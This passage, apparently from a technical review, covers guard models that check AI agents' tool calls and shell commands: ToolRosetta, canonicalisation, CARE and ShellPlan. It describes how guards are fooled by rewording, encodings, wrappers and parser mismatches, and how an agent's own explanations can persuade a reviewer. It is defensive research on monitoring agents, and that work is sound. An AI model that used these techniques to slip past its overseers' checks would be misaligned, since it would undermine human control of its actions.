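| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| TS-Guard | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| AgentDoG | 1.8 | 4.3 | rejects it | 18.8 |
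| ShieldAgent | 3.5 | 7.7 | rejects it | 22.5 |
| Safiron | 1.3 | 2.9 | rejects it | 43.1 |

The two findings agree for general-purpose models, because neither kind of change affects them much. The large effects all occur when specialised guards judge an action written as a shell command.

A guard can also manage without the request's exact wording, because the same information often appears elsewhere in its input. In about 60% of the steps, the history or the agent's reasoning repeats most of the request's content words. Gemini gave identical verdicts with and without the request in all 3,660 comparisons, so rewording the request could not affect it. But only the shell line states exactly what the agent is about to do, so a guard that misunderstands it has no other exact statement of the action to rely on.

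Research on guards that classify messages supports the same conclusion. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that guard models' safety scores varied widely when the text under judgement was paraphrased without changing its meaning. Training six open models to give paraphrases consistent scores reduced that variation by about 58%. Like ToolRosetta, these paraphrases change what the guard has to assess, whereas rewording a request changes only the background.

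The two ToolRosetta-style studies share authors, steps and most of the guards, so neither is an independent check on the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote most of the English rewordings, all the translations and the prose actions, and was also one of the guards, which may inflate its score.

### The same words with a different right answer

A guard should give an operation the same verdict only while the circumstances stay the same. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept each operation and its arguments fixed and changed the evidence about who had permitted it. A refund might be permitted while an employee's authority is active and forbidden once it is withdrawn. The operation was permitted in half of the 160 test inputs, so a guard that gave every operation one fixed verdict would be right half the time.

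Two of the eight guards judged all 160 operations correctly. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, allowed all 80 lawful operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. The study shows that a guard needs more information than the action itself to decide well. But it never varies how an action is written, so it can't show whether these guards would make the same decision about the same action in a different form.

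Jing and colleagues also found a problem with the format of the guard's own answers. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review with findings and evidence, between 117 and 124 of its 160 answers were unusable, mostly because of broken JSON in the runs they examined closely. The software blocked each of those operations, so they looked like correct refusals in a simple count of blocked actions. Forcing the model to produce valid JSON made every answer usable, and the number of lawful operations allowed rose from 10–13 of 80 to 68 or 69. A developer who tests a guard on prose should also count format errors separately from refusals, because otherwise a guard that can't parse sentences will appear to be cautious.

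### When the tool accepts a sentence

For ToolRosetta's code and shell forms, a parser of about forty lines turns the action back into the original call, which restores the guard's original verdict. This works because a program produced those forms by a reversible rule, whereas no such rule exists for a sentence like "Please get rid of the note called plan".

The notes guard lets this sentence through. Replacing the guard with a language model helps, but that model and the one in the tool may interpret the sentence differently. ToolRosetta gives an idea of how often this could happen. To check the prose versions, Demirkiran and Ernstberger asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to recover the tool and arguments from each. It got them exactly right for 1,745 of 1,921, or 91%. Most of the mismatches look trivial to a person. In some, the model took the full stop at the end of the sentence to be part of a value.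 But if the guard reads `delete plan` and the executor reads `delete plan.`, they are dealing with different notes. Ordinary sentences are probably harder to interpret, since the test sentences had to quote every value word for word.

A sentence also has no complete canonical form. People can ask for a deletion in endlessly many ways, and "get rid of the one I wrote yesterday" refers to a different note each day. "Tidy up my notes" doesn't settle on any command at all. So the guard should judge the structured action that comes out of the translation:

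1. The model in the tool translates the sentence once, into a list of structured actions. If the meaning is unclear, it returns none and the tool asks what the user wants.
2. Ordinary code checks that each action is a known command with permitted arguments.
3. The guard applies the policy to each action.
4. If the policy requires approval, the user sees the structured action with the original sentence beside it.
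5. The tool runs the stored action and never goes back to the sentence.

Suppose the owner wants to approve every deletion and every overwrite. Some sentences would then come out as follows:

| Sentence | Structured action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Please get rid of the note called plan" | `delete plan` | ask |
| "Show me the note about deleted files" | `show deleted-files` | allow |
| "Put a copy of plan over budget" | `show plan to=budget` | ask |
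| "Read me plan, then bin it" | `show plan`, then `delete plan` | ask before running either |
| "Tidy up my notes" | none | ask what the user means |

The guard no longer needs a list of English words for deletion, and the word "deleted" in a harmless request doesn't trigger it. The result still depends on the model translating the request correctly. If the model turns a request to show a note into `delete plan`, the guard catches the deletion because it checks the command that will run. But if the model picks the wrong note to show, the guard allows the command and the user gets the wrong text.

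The fifth step is easy to get wrong. If a tool stores the sentence while it waits for approval and then translates it again, it may run a command that nobody approved. The second translation could differ because the notes have changed, the developer has updated the model, or the model's output varies from run to run. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's language study, one hosted model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under a placebo that altered only spaces. Translations may be more stable than verdicts, but one different translation is enough to delete the wrong note, so the approval has to be for one particular action.

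#### Databases that answer questions

Some database tools already check after translation. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an agent that turns a question into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and blocks nine kinds of statement that change the database, such as `insert`, `update` and `drop`. The check applies to the generated SQL, so the wording of the question doesn't matter. The check is still a denylist, so an owner would be safer also giving the tool a database account that can't write.

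*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a tool for analysing road-crash data that accepts only a single statement beginning with `SELECT` or `WITH`. The tool rejects prohibited write operations anywhere in the statement and checks the names in it against the database's actual structure. It repeats the read-only check immediately before the query runs. Its model can write several candidate queries for one question, so checking the question, or only one of the candidates, would not be enough.

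#### Tools that keep the translation to themselves

These designs require access to the translated query. If an outside service takes a sentence and acts on it directly, a guard on the agent's side can't inspect the resulting command. The owner can look for a mode in which the service returns its planned action before running it, or give the service a read-only account. If neither is possible, the guard should hold every sentence for the user's approval, though the user will be approving a description of the action before its details are set.

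An agent that delegates work to a second agent also sends a sentence to a tool, and that sentence may lead to hundreds of actions, so no single structured action can represent it. Anthropic runs Claude Code's automatic reviewer when the first agent hands over the task, and again on the second agent's tool calls. The check at the handover matters because the second agent receives the instruction as though the user had written it, so anything the first agent added would look authorised. When the second agent returns its work, the reviewer examines that agent's history and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

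### Does the structured action lose the user's intent?

`delete plan` arguably leaves out information needed to make a good decision. A user who wrote "delete plan, I've copied everything into budget" has clearly authorised the deletion. If the user wrote "clean up a bit" and the agent chose which note to delete, the command is the same but the user's authorisation is much weaker.

The objection is right that the command leaves out what the user asked for. When Anthropic gave its reviewer only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The version Anthropic chose also receives the user's messages. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex that also considers what the user wanted, and may approve a risky action that the user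 explicitly requested.

The guard can use the structured action to determine what the tool will do and the user's words to determine whether the user agreed to it. If the two conflict over what the tool will do, the guard goes by the action, so it treats a deletion as a deletion even when a sentence describes it as "a quick look".

It also matters who wrote the prose. In the notes example the agent wrote the sentence, so a phrase such as "the user has already approved this" is only the agent's claim. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before its reviewer sees the call, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to allow it. ToolRosetta suggests that whether this helps depends on the guard. Without the agent's reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of wrongly blocking safe AgentDojo steps fell by 3.2 points and it caught as many of the unsafe ones, whereas AgentDoG's rate of wrongly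 blocking safe steps rose by 11.9 points. On AgentHarm, removing the reasoning lowered Gemini's detection rate by 4.4 points when the user's request was also missing, but did not lower it when the request was included. A developer who removes the agent's reasoning should therefore keep the user's request.

Reviewers are still worse at judging what the user intended than at recognizing a dangerous action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the dangerous action but took something the user said as consent when it didn't cover that action. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and that testers found ways to mislead it. They don't expect reviewers of this kind to provide firm guarantees. For an irreversible action, the owner can require a person to make the final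 decision, however the sentence is worded. The notes policy already does this for deletions, and it works once the guard can see that the sentence has been turned into a deletion.

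## Canonicalising a command before the check

Once a tool has turned a sentence into `delete plan`, the guard no longer needs a rule for every way of asking for a deletion. Similarly, a guard that converts each command to its canonical form needs one rule per action instead of one per spelling, provided it applies the rule after the conversion.

### The ordering rule

MITRE's *CWE-180*, a July 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weakness types, describes software that validates its input before canonicalising it, and so misses data that becomes invalid only after the conversion. In its example, a program checks that a path starts with `/safe_dir/` and then simplifies it, so a path containing `..` can pass the check and lead somewhere else. The fix is to simplify the path first and then check the result.

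MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. Suppose a guard must hold any request for the note "my-plan", and a request contains `my%252Dplan`. In a web address, `%25` stands for a percent sign, so decoding once gives `my%2Dplan`, which isn't the protected name. If the guard lets that through and the tool decodes it again, the tool opens "my-plan". The guard must therefore undo exactly the encodings that the tool undoes, and nothing may decode the text again after the check.

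### How network monitors dealt with ambiguity

Network security researchers had already built a system on this principle. An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic entering a site for attacks. If it only observes a copy of the traffic, it may interpret a packet differently from the computer that receives it, and an attacker can send packets that exploit the difference. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normaliser, a device in the path of the traffic that removes the ambiguities before the detection system sees them. Another group had invented the same basic idea at about the same time and called it a protocol scrubber.

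In one of their examples, a sender transmits a four-letter word one letter per packet, but sends two versions of each letter, one from "root" and one from "nice". Some computers keep the first version they receive and others keep the second, and some packets may expire on the way, so the receiver could end up with any of 2⁴ = 16 words. The normaliser keeps whichever version of each letter reaches it first and overwrites the later one, so the monitor and the receiver both get "noct".

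A monitor could instead follow every possible reading at once. Handley and colleagues found this workable when there are only a few readings, but each additional ambiguous packet can double the number, and an attacker can send as many as they like.

To find the ambiguities, they went through the packet headers field by field and asked how different computers might treat each value. They identified 73 normalisations, and their program, norm, performed 54 of them. Some of the normalisations block no known attack, such as setting unused padding to zero. They included these because they expected to overlook some attacks and wanted to reduce the opportunities for them.

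Some normalisations interfere with legitimate traffic. Every packet carries a limit on how many network devices may forward it. If the normaliser raises a low limit, a packet that the monitor sees is more likely to reach its destination, but this breaks `traceroute`, a diagnostic program that deliberately sets low limits to map a route. Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site.

A traffic normaliser sends the cleaned packets on to the receiver. If a command guard instead canonicalises a copy of the command line, checks the copy and passes the original to a shell, its rules become simpler, but the shell still interprets the original text, not the copy that was checked.

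### From a line of text to a typed action

For the notes tool, a normaliser could work in five steps:

1. **Decode.** The call arrives as JSON, which allows a character to appear as a numeric code. The normaliser converts these codes to ordinary characters, as the tool will.
2. **Parse.** It splits the line at semicolons, trims each piece, separates the verb from its arguments and puts the verb in lower case.
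3. **Unwrap.** It reduces `again 3 show plan` to `show plan` and records the number of repetitions.
4. **Resolve names.** It replaces `remove` with `delete` and looks up which stored note each name refers to. A normaliser for a file tool would resolve paths and links here.
5. **Emit a typed action.** It produces a record with fixed fields, much like CAVA's, for the operation, the notes it reads and the notes it changes. For `show plan to=budget`, the record lists "budget" as a note that the command overwrites.

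A normaliser has to apply its steps in the same order as the executor. A shell splits a line into words before it removes quotation marks, so a normaliser that removed the marks first would split a quoted argument containing spaces into several arguments.

The guard's rule can now be "ask if any action deletes a note". Here is what happens to the six lines that delete "plan":

| Line | Result of parsing | Typed action | Guard |
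|---|---|---|---|
| `delete plan` | `delete` with one name | delete "plan" | asks |
| `␣delete plan` | `delete` with one name | delete "plan" | asks |
| `Delete plan` | `delete` with one name | delete "plan" | asks |
| `remove plan` | `remove` with one name | delete "plan" | asks |
| `show plan; delete plan` | two commands | show "plan", then delete "plan" | asks before running either |
| `Please get rid of the note called plan` | failure, because `please` isn't a verb | none | holds the line |

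This rule stops all six, whereas the original caught only one. It also lets `show delete-later` run, since that only reads a note. After the guard holds the sentence, the tool can translate it into a command and send that through the same five steps.

The normaliser also needs to use the same rule as the tool to tell commands from sentences. `Show plans` could be a command to display a note called "plans" or a request to see every plan. If the normaliser parses it as a command and the tool parses it as a sentence, the guard approves something other than what runs.

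### What a normaliser has to guarantee

The same line, with the same files and settings, should always produce the same canonical form. Otherwise, the guard could prompt for approval of a command on one run and allow it on the next.

Running the normaliser on its own output should also change nothing. This property, called idempotence, means that N(N(*s*)) = N(*s*) for every text *s*, where N is the normaliser. Handley and colleagues tested it by feeding norm's output back into norm and confirming that the packets did not change. They kept the test traffic so they could repeat the checks automatically after every change to the program.

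A normaliser that turns text into text is hard to make idempotent. Decoding `my%252Dplan` gives `my%2Dplan`, which a second pass would decode again. Decoding until nothing changes would make the normaliser idempotent, but it would also merge two names that the tool treats as different. Removing quotation marks causes a similar problem, because `show "my plan"` becomes a command with two names. The normaliser can restore the encoding or quotation marks when it writes out its result. A typed action avoids the problem because it stores the name as data that needs no further decoding. A developer can test a typed action by writing it out as a command and parsing that command, which should give back the same action.

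The normaliser needs a limit on how many layers it unwraps, or a command with thousands of nested wrappers could exhaust the machine's resources. When it reaches that limit, the guard should hold the command back. If the guard judged the half-unwrapped command instead, an attacker could get past it by adding one more layer than the limit allows. Handley and colleagues capped the memory that their normaliser, norm, could use for incomplete packets, and discarded the oldest ones when it filled up. This was safe because norm sat in the traffic's path, so the packets it discarded never reached the receiver.

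Canonicalising a command must not run any part of it. To find out what `echo $(ls)` prints, a normaliser would have to run `ls`, which the guard hasn't approved yet. The normaliser can still look up facts such as where a link leads. Li's ShellPlan also runs a few fixed, read-only queries of its own, for example to read a project's `git` settings, but takes none of them from the proposed command.

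The guard should keep the original text beside the canonical form. The person approving the call may want to see what the agent wrote, and an investigator will need it if the normaliser made a mistake. Rules can match either version, though a rule that searches the original for dangerous words will again raise false alarms about commands that only mention them.

Finally, a line that the normaliser cannot parse has no canonical form, so the guard should fail closed.

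### Why no normaliser is exact for a full shell

Nobody can write an exact normaliser for a full shell language, which would give two command texts the same canonical form if and only if they have the same effects in every state.

No program can be an exact normaliser for all scripts, giving two scripts the same canonical form exactly when their effects are the same. Suppose P is a script that only does arithmetic on variables, in loops. The scripts `P` and `P; ls` have the same effect exactly when P runs forever, because otherwise the second goes on to run `ls`. Comparing their canonical forms would therefore show whether P ever finishes, which no program can determine for every script. This is the halting problem, whose undecidability goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Strictly speaking, the proof doesn't cover a real computer, because its memory is finite, but trying every state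 it could reach is infeasible.

Agents seldom write scripts of this kind. A guard will much sooner meet a command whose effects depend on something outside its text, such as the value of the variable in `ls $dirs` or the contents of a script file. Handley and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with packets. One field in a packet can mark a letter as urgent. If it marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program reads either "robot" or "root", depending on a setting. The normaliser has no access to that setting, so it cannot determine which reading is correct.

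As with web addresses, a guard must never give the same canonical form to two commands with different effects. It may give different forms to two commands with the same effect, as long as it holds any command whose form it doesn't recognise.

The usual way to get reliable canonical forms is to accept only part of the shell language and escalate the rest. Li's ShellPlan accepts simple commands joined by `;`, `&&`, `||` or `|`. Arguments may contain variables, file patterns and nested commands, but the program name must appear literally. The grammar has no loops, so every accepted line becomes a finite tree. OpenAI's Codex accepts only commands made of plain words, joined by the same four operators.

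The narrower grammar is easier to parse correctly but interrupts people more often. Codex held about three times as many of Li's harmless everyday commands as ShellPlan did. The grammars may not account for the whole gap, because the two guards also treat individual programs differently. With either grammar, the guard still needs rules specifying which arguments are permitted.

### CARE

CARE, by Liu and colleagues, canonicalises a command before scoring it. The name stands for the system's three stages, Canonicalization, Attribution and Resolution. CARE covers the whole shell language instead of a restricted part, and it aims to recognise dangerous commands, not to prove that a command is safe.

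#### The three stages

The first stage removes wrappers, normalises quotation marks and escapes, decodes encoded text up to a limit, and undoes some simple disguises. It works in a single pass and starts no other program. CARE uses the resulting canonical text only for its own checks. If it allows the command, the shell receives the original text.

The second stage scores the canonical command *c*:

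score(*c*) = 0.3 *s*<sub>sem</sub> + 0.3 *s*<sub>path</sub> + 0.3 *s*<sub>pat</sub> + 0.1 δ<sub>struct</sub>

Each of the four terms runs from 0 to 1:

- *s*<sub>sem</sub> depends on the kind of program. Programs that only read score 0, network transfers 0.40 and destructive commands 1. Risky options add to the score.
- *s*<sub>path</sub> is the score of the most sensitive file involved. Writing to a system file scores much higher than reading it, while files that hold secrets score high either way.
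- *s*<sub>pat</sub> is the strongest match among 139 patterns of dangerous commands, weighted by how well established the pattern's source is.
- δ<sub>struct</sub> covers the shape of the line. An ordinary pipe between two programs scores 0.05, and a pipe into an interpreter scores 1.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. A command that scores in between gets a warning and goes to the third stage. For example, Liu and colleagues trace a harmless command that copies a finished build to another machine. It scores 0.40 as a network transfer, 0 for its paths, 0.75 for matching a pattern and 0 for structure. The weighted total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial.

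In the third stage, CARE immediately blocks a command that has drawn a warning if it finds certain strong evidence, such as a write to a protected file. Otherwise it sends the command to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with instructions to refuse when uncertain. The model allowed the copying command.

CARE recognises about 250 program names. Any other program gets 0.35 for *s*<sub>sem</sub>, which adds only 0.105 after weighting (0.3 × 0.35), so the command runs unless there is other evidence against it. For these programs, CARE therefore behaves much like a denylist.

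#### Results on 549 commands

The main test had 220 dangerous commands, mostly from public collections of simulated attacks, and 329 harmless ones. These are the results for CARE and some of the guards Liu and colleagues compared it with:

| Guard | Dangerous commands detected | False blocks | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a rebuilt version of a published rule-based guard | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
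| language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without the third stage | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE balances the two errors well here and takes little time. The median command took 0.24 ms because only 23 of the 549 reached the language model, though the slowest 1% took about 50 ms or more. The last two rows differ only because the model cleared three harmless commands that the second stage would have blocked. Three cases are too few to establish an improvement.

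With a detection rate of 75.91%, CARE still misses many dangerous commands. In Liu and colleagues' example of 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, it would stop about 76, miss about 24 and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones.

The result also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.82% and false blocks to 23.10%, measured before the language model was applied. Unfamiliar programs score 0.105 and plain network transfers score 0.12, both between the two thresholds, which probably explains much of the increase.

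The main test may overstate CARE's accuracy. Of the 220 dangerous commands, 137 come from a collection organised by ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 92 of CARE's 139 patterns refer to the same catalogue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the possible overlap and also tested CARE on other sources, where it wrongly blocked between 8% and 13% of harmless commands, including some chosen because they look dangerous. On snippets from published exploits, the 22 text patterns did better than CARE, with an F1 score of 81.52 against 66.33. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands a guard detects with the share of its blocks that are justified.

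In another test, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to malicious requests, and Liu and colleagues ran them in a sandbox. With no guard, 74.83% ran successfully. CARE without its third stage reduced this to 37.33%. Full CARE reduced it only to 52.50%, because the language model in the third stage released commands that the second stage had flagged. The same model had written the commands, which may have made it more inclined to accept them.

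#### How much the canonicalisation contributed

Liu and colleagues removed parts of CARE one at a time, with the third stage switched off:

| Part removed | Detected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| parsing and structure | 73.18% | 1.82% |
| kind of program | 42.27% | 1.82% |
| paths | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| patterns | 60.91% | 0.30% |

All of these versions include canonicalisation, as do the other experiments, which vary the weights, the thresholds and the sources of the patterns. Canonicalisation may therefore have contributed a great deal to CARE's lead or almost nothing. Comparing CARE with the 17.27% for text patterns doesn't isolate its effect either, because that guard had 22 patterns, while CARE had 139 and three other kinds of evidence.

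The paper also doesn't make clear what the first stage rewrites. The appendix that should list the rules instead lists warning signs in the structure of a line, so a reader has to check the published code. In one of the paper's worked examples, canonicalisation leaves a command inside a `bash -c` wrapper unchanged. CARE then scores the wrapper rather than the command it contains, although the language model blocked the command in this example.

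Liu and colleagues applied five techniques to 50 dangerous commands to make 250 disguised ones. This set is the closest thing to a test of canonicalisation, and the table shows how many of the disguised commands each guard detected.

| Technique | Text patterns | Language model judging every command | CARE without the third stage | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| altered word separators | 54% | 94% | 94% | 90% |
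| parts of the command in variables | 48% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| nested commands | 46% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| escapes and encodings | 24% | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| wrappers | 24% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

CARE did far better than text matching on every technique and was almost perfect on wrappers. It was weakest on escapes and encodings, where it missed 8 of 50. The language model, which had no canonicaliser, caught all 50 but wrongly blocked 25.2% of the harmless commands in this test, against 11.6% for CARE. The paper gives no detection rate for the 50 commands before they were disguised. If CARE would have missed some of them undisguised, the disguises lowered its detection rate by less than a reader would infer from the table.

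Running CARE on this set twice, with the first stage on and off, would show directly what canonicalisation adds.

#### Commands that CARE cannot parse

CARE only partly fails closed. When it cannot parse a command, it denies the command if the text contains a high-risk word and otherwise continues scoring it. Liu and colleagues took 65 dangerous Bash commands and wrapped each one for three other shells. The parser failed on about seven of the 65 Bash versions (11%). Liu and colleagues describe these failures as denials, not as ways past the guard.

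CARE detected 89% of the Bash versions and 100% of the versions wrapped for zsh, and seven decisions changed between the two. If CARE had already been blocking every command it couldn't parse, its detection rate for Bash should have been higher, unless the table leaves parse failures out of that rate. The simpler reading is that CARE allowed seven dangerous commands and blocked the same seven once they had a wrapper. That would mean the component meant to make decisions independent of a command's form failed to do so. A rule that holds every unparsed line for approval would remove the doubt, but it would also produce more prompts.

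### A normaliser is one more parser

A normaliser can misparse a line just as the guard's old parser did. At least three of the parse divergences that Li catalogued came from steps that rewrite or mask part of a line before the check. The developers had added those steps to help the checker parse the command, but the steps let prohibited commands through.

This is a serious objection to adding a rewriting step casually, but a check without that step still has to interpret the command. The notes guard that compares the first seven characters of a line also relies on a very poor assumption about how the tool will read it. An explicit normaliser at least puts the assumption where a developer can test it.

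For a small tool, the developer can avoid most disagreements by having the guard call the tool's own parser. In the notes tool, this is the code that already splits lines and translates aliases. A shell's parser is harder to reuse because the shell alternates between parsing and executing. A guard for a shell could instead run two parsers and hold any line on which they differ. This only helps if different people wrote the parsers, as shown by the two products that shared one faulty parser.

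A careless rewrite can break a command that would have worked if the tool runs the canonical form instead of the original text. For example, if the normaliser drops the quotation marks from `show "meeting notes"`, the tool looks for two notes. If it lowercases the whole line and the tool treats "Plan" and "plan" as different notes, the agent gets the wrong note.

Running the canonical form still removes the second parse, so the guard checks the same deletion that the tool carries out. A bad rewrite then usually causes an error that the agent can report or work around. If the guard canonicalises only a copy and misreads a deletion, the original command runs and nobody notices until someone looks for the note.

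## Running exactly what was approved

Running the structure that the guard checked, with no second parse, rules out the guard and the executor parsing a command differently, while a better normaliser only makes this rarer.

### Three ways to hand over an approved command

The simplest design checks the line and then passes on the original text. CARE and all eight coding agents in Li's tests use this design. It guarantees nothing about what runs unless somebody has shown that the two parsers agree on every line the guard allows.

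In the second design, the guard writes the checked structure back out as text and sends that. Handley and colleagues' traffic normaliser did this with packets. Anything the guard did not parse into the structure is dropped. But the executor still parses the new text, so the guard has to quote every value correctly. Suppose a note is called "plan; delete budget" and the guard has approved showing it. If the guard leaves out the quotation marks, it sends `show plan; delete budget`, and the tool deletes a note.

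If the rewritten line still contains `$dirs`, the shell fills in the value after the check. The guard could fill it in first, but the value may then be out of date, because an earlier command on the same line can change the files or settings that a later one depends on.

The third design gives the executor the structure itself. The notes tool would call its own delete function with the name "plan". On Linux, a program can start another with `execve`, an operating-system call that takes the new program's location and a list of arguments. A semicolon inside an argument is an ordinary character, because nothing splits the list again.

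| What the executor receives | What can still differ from what the guard checked |
|---|---|
| the original text | the commands, their arguments and everything the shell expands |
| text written from the checked structure | values with faulty quoting, and everything the shell expands |
| the checked structure | how each program interprets its own arguments, and files that change before the run |

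The last row shows why direct launch still needs argument specifications. If the program is itself a shell, it will parse its argument as a new command line, and the same problem recurs.

An agent can also avoid command text. Jing's gate accepts requests that name an operation, absolute paths and typed arguments, so it has no shell syntax to parse. But most coding agents write shell lines. ShellPlan is Li's attempt to run those lines safely without a shell.

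### How ShellPlan runs a line

ShellPlan first compiles the line into a plan. A plan *P* is either a single command *c* or two smaller plans joined by one of four operators:

*P* ::= *c* | *P* `;` *P* | *P* `&&` *P* | *P* `||` *P* | *P* `|` *P*

*c* = ⟨*A*, *w*₀ *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, *R*⟩

Here *A* holds any variables set at the start of the command, *w*₀ is the program's name, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are its arguments, and *R* lists its redirections. An argument may contain a nested command, which is itself a smaller plan. ShellPlan escalates any line that doesn't fit this grammar.

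It then checks every command in the plan, including nested ones, against five conditions:

1. The policy permits the program, and the program is not an interpreter or one that runs other commands.
2. If ShellPlan has a specification for the program, the arguments fit it.
3. Any variables set at the start are on a short list of harmless ones.
4. Redirections lead only to permitted places.
5. If `git` runs in a pipe, no command running at the same time writes a file by redirection or lacks a specification.

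ShellPlan needs the fifth condition because it inspects the project's `git` settings before it starts `git`, and another program in the pipe could change them afterward. If any command fails any condition, the whole line waits.

Take `ls $dirs && wc *.txt`, where `dirs` holds `old new` and `wc` counts the lines and words in files:

| Stage | `ls $dirs` | `wc *.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| plan | `ls` with one variable | `wc` with one file pattern |
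| first check | passes | passes |
| expansion | `old` and `new` | `a.txt` and `b.txt`, if `ls` succeeded |
| second check | passes | passes |
| launch | `ls` with two arguments | `wc` with two arguments |

The second check matters because an attacker may control the files in the project. The first check examines only the pattern `*.txt`, and once that pattern expands, a file whose name starts with a hyphen can look like an option. A drawback of the second check is that if it stops `wc`, `ls` has already run. That does no harm when commands only read, but a line that changes files could stop halfway.

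A read-only policy lets a command redirect output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. A policy that permits writing keeps redirected output inside the project and away from `git`'s own files. ShellPlan checks the destination before the run and again as it opens the file, going through the path one folder at a time and refusing links. Li tested this by having another process repeatedly swap a folder for a link to somewhere else. In 1,000 rounds, no write landed outside the project, although 741 rounds ended in an error that the program did not handle.

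ShellPlan's verdict has no effect on the sandbox, so whatever limits the operating system places on commands stay in force after approval.

### The two theorems and their assumptions

Li's first theorem, Single Interpretation, has two parts. If ShellPlan cannot compile a line or the plan fails a check, ShellPlan runs none of the line's commands, opens none of its output files, and may run only a few fixed, read-only queries of its own. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts no programs except those queries and the commands in the plan that also pass the second check, and no part of the text ever reaches a shell.

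The proof is by induction on the height of the plan. A nested command is always a smaller plan, so if the claim holds for smaller plans, it holds for the one that contains them. The theorem assumes that the code matches the model in the proof, but it assumes nothing about how programs behave once they start.

The second theorem, Effect Containment, limits what an approved plan can do. It covers only plans in which every program has a specification, and it needs two assumptions:

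- The environment variables, settings and programs outside the project are trustworthy. The attacker controls only the project's files and the text the agent reads.
- Each program behaves as its specification describes. Given permitted arguments, it writes no unexpected files and starts no unexpected programs.

Under these assumptions, the only programs that run are those in the plan, ShellPlan's own queries, and helpers that the trusted settings specify. Except for files those helpers write, the only files written are permitted redirection targets, temporary files made by `sort`, and an index that `git` refreshes when it reports on a project.

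Neither theorem limits what a command may read, so an approved command could still print a secret. They also don't prove that ShellPlan interprets a line as Bash would. Li tested that separately, and all 343 comparisons on commands from one set of real coding sessions gave identical results. On a collection of 1,523 shell commands, ShellPlan admitted 434, and its result genuinely differed from Bash's for one. A nested command received nothing when it should have received the previous program's output, so the output was wrong, but only approved programs ran.

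The second theorem does not cover programs without specifications. When Li also permitted a popular program for running tests, 44 of 398 admitted commands had prohibited effects, and all 44 were test runs.

Getting the code to match the model took work. Two rounds of audits on earlier versions found 14 security faults. In a third round, on the version that Li evaluated, none of 21 active attacks got past the read-only policy, but one known gap remained in the policy that permits writing.

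### Fewer successful attacks and fewer finished tasks

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 active attack cases that Li used against the eight products. Li also gave ten language models nine tasks containing attacks and ten harmless ones, and ran each task with four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Successful attacks, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
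| none | 62 | 93 | none |
| a guard based on Roo Code's | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| a language model judging each command | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The model judge ran on a remote service, which accounts for some of the six seconds it took. No attack succeeded against ShellPlan in 90 attempts, but the 95% interval for the attack success rate still extends to 4.1%. In a second test, attacks designed to be harder to notice succeeded in 0 of 250 runs, compared with 146 successes without a guard.

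Agents using ShellPlan completed 19 fewer harmless tasks than the unprotected agents. The four smaller models accounted for 15 of those losses, dropping from 33 of 40 tasks to 18. The six most capable models completed 56 of 60, including all 36 ordinary development tasks. The other 24 were deliberately written to involve shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the benchmark probably overstates how often a capable model would fail in everyday work.

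Capable models recover from a held command because they can rewrite it. ShellPlan held at least one command in 54 of the harmless runs. The agent tried a different shell command in 38 of those runs, and 36 of the 54 tasks still succeeded. Nobody was available to approve held commands in this test. A person would have let more tasks finish, but would have been interrupted to do so.

How many commands ShellPlan admits depends on the agent's habits. In recordings of 48 real sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, it admitted 343 of 456 steps that only read files, or 75%. Codex's checker admitted 73%. On the 12 OpenHands sessions, ShellPlan admitted none of the 108 such steps, because the agent habitually uses `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Every command in those sessions, about 29 per session, would have waited. A harness could remove most of the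 need for `cd` by letting the agent name the folder in a separate field of the tool call.

The preprint is unreviewed, and Li plans to release the code only after publication and the end of the disclosure period, so nobody outside the project can yet repeat the tests or check the full proofs. Its figures for how few attacks get through and how much work is lost need an independent test, but the argument for running the checked structure doesn't depend on them.

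### LeanGuard and calls with unknown effects

LeanGuard, the guard in *LEANGUARD* (a paper from November 2026), starts from structured tool calls, so there is usually no command text to parse twice. Before each call, an adapter takes a snapshot of the system's state and works out the facts that the policy needs. The guard then applies this rule:

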